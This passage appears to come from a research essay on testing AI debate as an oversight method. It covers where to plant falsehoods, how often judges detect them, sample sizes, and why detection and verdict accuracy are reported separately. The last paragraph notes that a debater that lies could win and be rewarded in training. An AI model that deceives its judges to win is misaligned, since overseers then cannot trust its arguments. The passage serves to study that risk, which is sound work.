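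The result could depend on where the experimenters plant the falsehood. Judges who check three subclaims at random find it 30 per cent of the time. Judges who check the three with the largest contributions find it whenever it is one of those three, and never otherwise. An experiment that used only influential falsehoods would make the scores look excellent, so half of the falsehoods should have little influence. Some debates should contain no falsehood, to measure how often judges accuse a true subclaim.

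If 40 per cent of judges find the falsehood without help, detecting a rise to 55 per cent takes about 170 judges per group. Testing influential and uninfluential falsehoods separately doubles the total to about 1,360 judges. Carro and colleagues' five human experiments had 507 between them. A trial with model judges would be cheaper, but it couldn't replace the human trial because people and models responded so differently to the same debates.

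The experimenters should report detection and the accuracy of the second verdict separately. A judge who misses a falsehood that has no influence on the verdict may still reach the right one, which is enough for someone who only needs the answer. In training, though, the debater who told the lie might win and be rewarded for it.
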